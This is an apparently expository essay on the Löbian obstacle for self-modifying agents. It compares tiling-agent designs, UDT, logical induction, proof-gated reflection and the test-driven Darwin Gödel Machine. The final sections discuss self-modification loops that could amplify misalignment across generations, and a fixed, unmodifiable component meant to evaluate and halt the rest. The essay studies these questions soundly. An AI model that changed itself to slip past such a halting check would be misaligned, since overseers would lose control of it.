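An axiom of the form "if PPT proves C, then C" for every C would make PPT inconsistent, and several commenters suspected that the new axioms amounted to this. One of them passed on an observation by Marcello Herreshoff: the sentence 0 = 1 does not mention K, so lowering K leaves it unchanged, and PPT seems to have the axiom "if PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Fallenstein replied that the axiom has an additional condition:

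if K > 0 and PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

To apply Löb's theorem, PPT would have to prove K > 0. It cannot, because its axioms are all true when K is 0. So PPT proves only that if K > 0, then PPT is consistent.

Adding "K = 12" to PPT as an axiom gives a sound theory that proves PPT consistent. Its axioms still refer to proofs in PPT, so it does not prove its own consistency. If we also rewrote the axioms to refer to proofs in the enlarged theory, that theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

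Substituting the refuser R for Y in the self-acceptance proof is another check. For the direct agent, this led to a contradiction. Here it yields "if K > 0 and the K-agent accepts R, then R is safe for K − 1 steps". R is safe for only zero steps, so if the K-agent accepts R, K is at most 1. This is not a contradiction, because PPT does not prove that K is greater than 1.

PPT still involves a descent through weaker theories, indexed by the value of K. Replacing K with a number n in the axioms gives a theory equivalent to PA(n), provided that we state the axioms of PA(n) for formulas with a variable. For n = 0 the new axioms add nothing, so any theorem of PPT that does not mention K is already a theorem of PA. For n = 1 they express trust in PA. PPT then proves "if K = 1, then φ" for every theorem φ of PA(1), so for n = 2 the axioms express trust in PA(1), and so on. With K = 7, the parent's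 proof is a proof in PA(7), and it uses the copy's proofs as proofs in PA(6). The parent and the copy can have identical code because neither contains the value of K.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, extends parametric polymorphism to its goal-directed agents. According to its abstract, technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but the underlying puzzles are "only partially addressed". Fallenstein returned to the loss of strength in a 2013 note, "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", listed in Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle*.

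### What each design asks an observer to trust

Let T be PA, and let the K-agent search without limit. We can then calculate its safety depth as we did for S.

Suppose the K-agent accepts Y, but a chain of m programs from Y ends in a refusal. PPT proves Safe_K(Y) and can also check the chain, so it proves K < m. PPT therefore refutes K = m, so PA(m) is inconsistent.

Conversely, suppose PA(m) is inconsistent for some m ≥ 1. Then PPT proves K ≠ m. If K is positive and PPT proves K < m, the axiom for this formula gives K − 1 < m, which together with K ≠ m gives K < m. By Löb's theorem, PPT therefore proves K < m. Since Yₘ is safe for K steps exactly when K < m, the K-agent accepts Yₘ. So for n ≥ 2, the K-agent is safe for n steps if and only if PA(n−1) is consistent.

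The next table compares the four designs. □ stands for provability in PA.

| Agent | Safe for n ≥ 2 steps exactly when | Accepts A? | Accepts B? | Accepts S? | Accepts the K-agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent, A | ¬□⊥ | no | no | no | no |
| G-agent, B | ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Step-counting agent, S | ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| K-agent | PA(n−1) is consistent | yes | yes | yes | yes |

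The last row follows from cousin_it's induction. If K is positive, PPT trusts whatever PA proves, which is enough for the induction to show that S is safe. So if S accepts Y, PPT proves that Y is safe for K steps, and the K-agent accepts Y. The K-agent also accepts M and B⁺, which both B and S reject. In the other direction, S would need a proof in PA that if PA is consistent, so is PA(1), and there is no such proof.

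The K-agent accepts the most programs and requires the most trust. Someone who believes only the statements ¬□ⁿ⊥ can conclude that every program in a chain from B or S says yes to chocolate. These beliefs are not enough to certify even the first successor of the K-agent, because that requires the consistency of PA(1). PA(1) proves all the statements ¬□ⁿ⊥, so if they implied its consistency, PA(1) would prove its own consistency. But an observer who believes that PA is sound can accept the soundness of PA(1), then of PA(2), and so on, and has no reason to treat the K-agent differently from B or S.

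B and S ask for the same trust, but S accepts more, because it looks only at when a refusal could occur.

Wei Dai asked Fallenstein by email for a problem that K solves and a self-referential program does not. Fallenstein had no example. The chocolate game is not one either, because the K-agent's advantage over S in the table comes from the theories the two agents use. A step-counting agent that works in PA(ω), which combines all the theories PA(n), accepts the K-agent, since the consistency of PA(ω) implies that of every PA(n). The K-agent rejects this agent because a proof of its safety, read with K = 2, would give a proof in PA(2) that PA(ω) is consistent.

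## What this implies for agents that modify themselves

In the chocolate game, a program deals with successors only when it answers one special question. A system that modified itself outside the game could also edit a file, assemble a second computer or pay somebody to do so, and none of these actions would be labelled as choosing a successor. The good-predicate G is useful outside the game only if it can cover such actions and the successors it allows are worth having.

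### A copy built out of transistors

In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Wei Dai asked what the doubling game leaves out of the real problem. Yudkowsky answered in 2012 that it omits the continuity between replacing oneself and acting in the world. Every self-quoting design that he and Marcello Herreshoff had considered used one rule for "modify myself" and another for "do something in the environment". Such an agent can hand control to a copy offered to it as source code. If it builds the same copy out of transistors, the special rule does not apply, and the agent has to predict the new machine as it would any other physical process. Yudkowsky called this boundary arbitrary, because the agent places different amounts of mathematical trust in processes on either side. He also said that such an agent cannot judge actions simply by their predicted consequences,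 though he still thought self-quoting designs were worth exploring.

The objection clearly applies to Q, which compares source code. The G-agent B gives no privilege to its own text, since it puts every program to the same test. But B still has a separate question for successors, so we need a version of G that covers actions in general. The diagonal lemma supplies one:

Good(b) ↔ the action b does no direct harm, and □Good(c) holds for every action c of every program that b sets running.

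Suppose an agent takes an action b if and only if T proves Good(b), and let b be building a copy of the agent out of transistors. T must prove that the construction does no direct harm and that the finished machine will run the agent's code. From the code, T then proves the remaining clause of Good(b), that the machine takes an action c only if □Good(c). The agent may therefore build its copy, and this requires no special rule for self-modification. The posts on the game do not work out this extension, although Payor expected the idea to adapt to the usual versions of the problem.

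The agent still relies on a boundary, now drawn between programs that act and ordinary mechanisms. T must rule out direct harm, but for effects that pass through another program's decisions, it need only prove that proofs will exist. If we class the transistor machine as an ordinary mechanism, everything it does counts as a direct effect of building it, so T must prove all of those effects harmless, and the agent is in the same position as the direct agent. Somebody therefore has to decide which machines count as programs that act. The choice hardly matters for a thermostat, because T can predict what it will do, but it determines whether the agent may build a machine that searches for proofs.

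As Yudkowsky pointed out, the agent still builds its copy without any proof in T that the results will be harmless. An outside observer who trusts T can draw that conclusion, but only for goals whose failure would occur at some finite time, because a similar definition for goals that need only be met eventually would bring back procrastination.

### Children whose actions the parent cannot foresee

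Wei Dai replied that updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had already proposed, might avoid the special case. An agent using UDT chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In version 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. It evaluates each policy by assuming that all its copies, and all programs provably equivalent to it, follow the same policy. It therefore doesn't need a separate proof that a copy will do better than nothing when it considers making one.

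Yudkowsky responded that the parent must also trust the child in general, without working out in advance what it will do. This second requirement underlies his Vingean Principle.

A commenter objected that self-quoting programs can meet this demand too, and described a variant of the doubling game to show it. In each round the next program arrives encrypted. The key takes longer to compute as the rounds go on, and the time limit grows to match, so the first program can work out the moves of only finitely many successors. But each program can decrypt the next one, spend nearly all its time looking for a proof that the two are equivalent, and double if it finds one. The successors have more time than their parent and make decisions that it could not have calculated, but they are no better in any other way. Meeting Yudkowsky's demand is therefore not enough to make a design useful.

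The G-agent meets the demand in a stronger sense. It accepts successors that search longer than it does, knowing only the test they will apply, not which programs they will accept or when. B can accept a child that is unpredictable because it has more computing time, but not one that is unpredictable because it reasons from axioms B lacks.

### Successors that may do only what the parent would do

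Fallenstein objects that under Wei Dai's rule a successor can do only what its parent would do, so it cannot improve much. The same objection applies to the G-agent. In the chocolate game, the restriction applies only to which further successors a successor approves, so a successor of B could be better at chess or use less electricity without causing any difficulty. In the version for actions, the restriction applies to everything the successor does.

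In the same comment, Fallenstein also gave a reason for thinking the opposite. If an agent comes closer to an ideal maximiser of expected utility as its parameter n grows, Wei Dai's rule might allow an endless series of ever better agents. Wei Dai had already pointed out that his program AI_Q2(3) should accept even a version whose parameter is far too large to write out in digits.

The results for bounded searches support this second intuition. The bounded agent Bₖ accepts Bₘ, and Bₘ then accepts programs whose proofs are too long for Bₖ to find. The child does things its parent would not have done, but only things the parent would have done with more time. Faster hardware and better ways to find proofs are improvements of this kind.

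B rejects agents with stronger theories however long it searches for a proof, so its descendants can't gain new axioms. If T is sound, for example, no descendant of B will ever accept the harmless program M. Wei Dai conceded a similar limit for his own program. Fallenstein is therefore right to worry about what a line of G-agents can come to believe, but mostly wrong to worry about how well they can use what they already believe.

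If we ignore limits on the search, Wei Dai's program, working in PA(ω), would accept a version of itself that used a weaker theory whenever PA(ω) proves that it contains that theory. Wei Dai's rule leads to the equation for G, so the earlier argument for handovers to a weaker theory applies. Someone in the discussion had said that the program would accept such a version, because it needs only the relative consistency of the two theories. They withdrew the claim too soon, replying "Oops" when another commenter pointed out that the two programs look for proofs of different formulas, since each formula quotes its own program.

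Wei Dai suggested a different way past the limit. An agent that could assign probabilities to mathematical statements might choose among successors with different proof systems as a person would, by weighing each system's power against the risk that it is unsound. If the agent thought a stronger theory was 99.9% likely to be sound, it could accept a successor that uses the theory if the expected gain outweighed the 0.1% risk. Yudkowsky had insisted on proof because new risks at every modification add up. But if all later successors rely on the same theory, they share a single risk that it is unsound, so that risk does not grow with each modification.

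### Proofs about probabilities

The simplest way to bring in probability is to change what the agent has to prove. A commenter under *Working through a small tiling result* proposed that the agent accept a successor if it can prove the successor will very probably take the chocolate, with an allowed risk that shrinks with each generation. If the risks are 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8% and so on, they add up to less than 1% over any number of generations.

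This solves the problem of accumulating risk but not the problem of self-trust, which remains as long as the agent acts only on proofs, even proofs about probabilities. Suppose the programs on offer come at random and one in ten is the refuser. An agent accepts a program if T proves that the program is sufficiently unlikely to lead to a refusal. If T were inconsistent, the agent would accept the refuser whenever it came up, so there would be at least a 10% chance that the first program offered is the refuser and is accepted. A proof in T that this chance is below 10% would therefore prove that T is consistent.

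Payor replied that probabilities may be the right standard in realistic settings, but that anything that can be made to work with them should also work in logic once some missing pieces are in place. Payor also asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution on questions of safety. An agent that relies on proofs faces the same question about its axioms.

Using expected utility does not by itself remove the obstacle either. Fallenstein and Soares described an agent that compared expected utilities but still could not justify a successor like itself, because it acted only on proofs of those comparisons. In a later paper, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defend the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

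### Probabilities in place of proofs

The obstacle weakens when the agent acts on its probabilities without first proving anything about them. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025) base this claim on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Löb's proof fails if □φ is read as "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 90%", because condition D2, which the proof needs, no longer holds. The agent may give 90% to φ and 90% to "φ implies ψ" but only 80% to ψ, because there is a 10% chance that φ is false and a separate 10% chance that φ is true and ψ false. Löb's theorem fails for Rosser's notion of provability in a similar way, but here confidence falls gradually, with each inference.

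In 2012 it was unclear whether probability would help. Wei Dai thought that an agent with a "math intuition" module, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, might not face the problem. Yudkowsky had said after a talk that he and Herreshoff had looked for a probabilistic solution without success. Another participant expected the familiar paradoxes to return in a different form once someone made a concrete proposal. The probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues did turn out to be subject to one of them, the procrastination paradox.

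### What Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove

*Understanding Trust* defines trust in terms of preference rather than acceptance. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An agent trusts itself over time if its earlier stages trust its later ones. The definition is relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Suppose a robot considers rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead pretend to solder and then behave exactly as if it had rewired itself. In a fair world the two plans have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself.

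Demski finds this unsatisfying for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2012. One calculation settles the whole policy, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. UDT 1.0, the earlier version, is closer to the real problem because it chooses each action separately, while uncertain about its other choices. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it believes its other choice will probably be red, UDT 1.0 chooses red, although choosing green twice would pay more, so the agent has a good reason to modify itself.

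The main theorem therefore assumes there are no coordination problems. Its four-step proof shows that the agent gains nothing from a modification that would force one particular response, ā, to a later observation.

1. By a fairness assumption, the modification is worth as much as an action that only looks like it, given that the agent would respond with ā anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best pair of actions the agent could choose for now and for later.
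3. The agent expects its later choice, which it knows only as "whatever comes out best", to be worth at least as much as the later action in that best pair.
4. The agent knows that it will in fact choose by this rule, and it expects the rule to select the same later action when it considers that decision alone. So leaving itself unmodified is at least as good.

The result meets Yudkowsky's demand because the agent does not have to know which action it will take later. Step 3, an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, is the weak point. Demski compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and considers it almost a violation of the demand. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that the assumption can be relaxed, so that the agent may misjudge its later choice as long as the average error goes to zero as it learns.

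The theorem also requires that each modification change the response to only one observation and trigger no further modifications. The agent must form expectations about its own expectations too. Christiano and colleagues showed how to do this without contradiction, but their system can't be computed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport present their results as sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

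The theorem and G also guarantee different things. Under the theorem, an agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, but it may be indifferent, and then nothing stops it from doing so. The theorem also preserves whatever the agent values, good or bad. By contrast, the definition of G includes a requirement about behaviour, the chocolate clause, and if T is sound, every program in the chain meets it.

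Demski has since lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem, and thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to prove a safety predicate for every action. Those properties should include that they will persist, under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and researchers should then check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. This matters for the G-agent because its guarantee covers every chain, but a single false consistency statement is enough to break it. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

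### How far logical inductors trust themselves

An agent that acts on probabilities needs a way to assign them to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or disprove. The best-developed proposal is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as market prices and keeps revising them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

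Logical inductors have a form of self-trust that T cannot have. As Payor explains in the comments on *Working through a small tiling result*, an inductor comes to expect that its future probabilities will agree with its present ones. If we tell it that its later self gives a statement probability p, its own probability for the statement approaches p. This is a probabilistic analogue of "if T proves φ, then φ", and it applies even to statements the inductor currently considers unlikely.

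However, this guarantee is about the long run and sets no date by which the inductor's self-trust will be reliable. Demski notes that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Payor makes a similar point about safety, that the theory only guarantees that the total error is finite. Even a finite amount of error may be too much if a single failure can ruin the agent's goal.

Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting one's later actions. A limited theorem about actions covers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions at every step. Its utility depends on the infinite sequence of actions, but later actions make less and less difference. In the long run, the agent does not expect to gain by handing its next few choices to any efficiently computable rule, even after we rescale the gains so that later steps count fully.

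The theorem stops short of what a self-modifying agent would need:

- The number of steps for which the other rule takes over has to stay fixed. A longer handover needs more approximate equalities to hold at once, and the proof cannot guarantee this if their number keeps growing.
- The other rule must not depend on the inductor's own future probabilities, because the proof needs the inductor to work out the rule's actions explicitly. This excludes rivals of comparable ability, which are the interesting successors.
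- The inductor must judge actions well even after a past in which it behaved differently. Inductors tend to be accurate about what they usually do and unreliable about what they never do, and a rewrite of the agent's code belongs in the second group.

Logical induction therefore supports Wei Dai's guess that probabilistic reasoners would not face the obstacle from Löb's theorem in its original form. But the best result about their actions does not meet Yudkowsky's requirement, from the same discussion, that a parent trust its child without working out the child's actions in advance.

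### Modifications that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a system that can rewrite itself should accept only changes that come with proofs. The paper concerns programming languages that let a running program alter the interpreter executing it. Such languages were hard to reason about because a program's meaning could change while it ran. Amin argues that the proposal is now practical because proof checkers work at scale and language models can propose a change together with its proof.

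The design has three parts: a proposer, a gate, and a substrate, which is the system being modified. The proposer, which may be a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate checks the evidence, and if it passes, the change goes into the substrate. Nobody has to trust the proposer, just as Fallenstein and Soares's agent does not have to trust its suggester.

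In Amin's main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. A change must be a conservative extension, which may add new behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour, and the proof assistant Lean checks this. One change gives meaning to expressions with a number in place of a function, so that "2 applied to 3 and 4" yields 24. The gate accepts it because ordinary sums still give the same results. Another change would double every numerical result, and the gate rejects it because no proof exists.

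The gate's policy, its rule for what to admit, can also change, but only through the gate one level up. The trusted part is the kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, which Amin describes as independent of the system it guards. The standards at each level can therefore change, but the scheme does not require the kernel to approve its own replacement.

Amin does not discuss Löb's theorem, but we can work out what would happen if somebody offered the kernel a copy of itself. Suppose the kernel works in T and requires a proof that the copy will admit only conservative extensions. The kernel is then in the same position as the direct agent, except that the change that doubles every result replaces the refuser. So if T is consistent, the kernel must reject the copy. A policy modelled on G would avoid this, but people would then have to trust T themselves.

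Keeping the kernel fixed is a reasonable answer for a programming language, where people choose the kernel and can inspect it, but it does not show how a system could improve its own standard of proof. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and a theory of which substrates and gates cannot work together.

### Modifications that pass tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give up proof altogether in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They point out that even an extra tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

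Their system starts from one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.

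The experiments used language models from 2024 and early 2025. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% on another, up from 14.2%. When the researchers kept the agent that writes the modifications fixed, progress soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad modification made later improvement harder.

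Tests are good enough here largely because of the archive. If a modification breaks an agent, the broken agent takes up one place in the archive, and the search goes on from another. Twice along the line that led to the best agent, a version scored lower than its parent and still had better descendants. In the chocolate game, a single refusal anywhere in a chain counts as failure, and there is no earlier version to return to. Yudkowsky's argument for proof was about modifications like this, where a mistake is a catastrophe. The experiments with the archive ran in isolated environments with time limits, so they do not test that case.

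A test also measures only the new agent, not the agents it will later produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure for whole clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with its descendants. But a line of successors can behave well for as many generations as we choose to test and then fail, as the G-agents with a false axiom about consistency do.

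Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations. They report no harmful behaviour in the agents it produced. The agents cannot change how the archive works or how it selects parents, and the underlying language models stay the same. The researchers leave lifting the first restriction to future work, but they also suggest exploring a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

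Such a part would play the role of Amin's kernel, with tests in place of proofs. Demski has doubts about relying on a fixed upper level when the rest of the system comes from training and nobody knows what algorithm it runs. Demski argues that we then cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.
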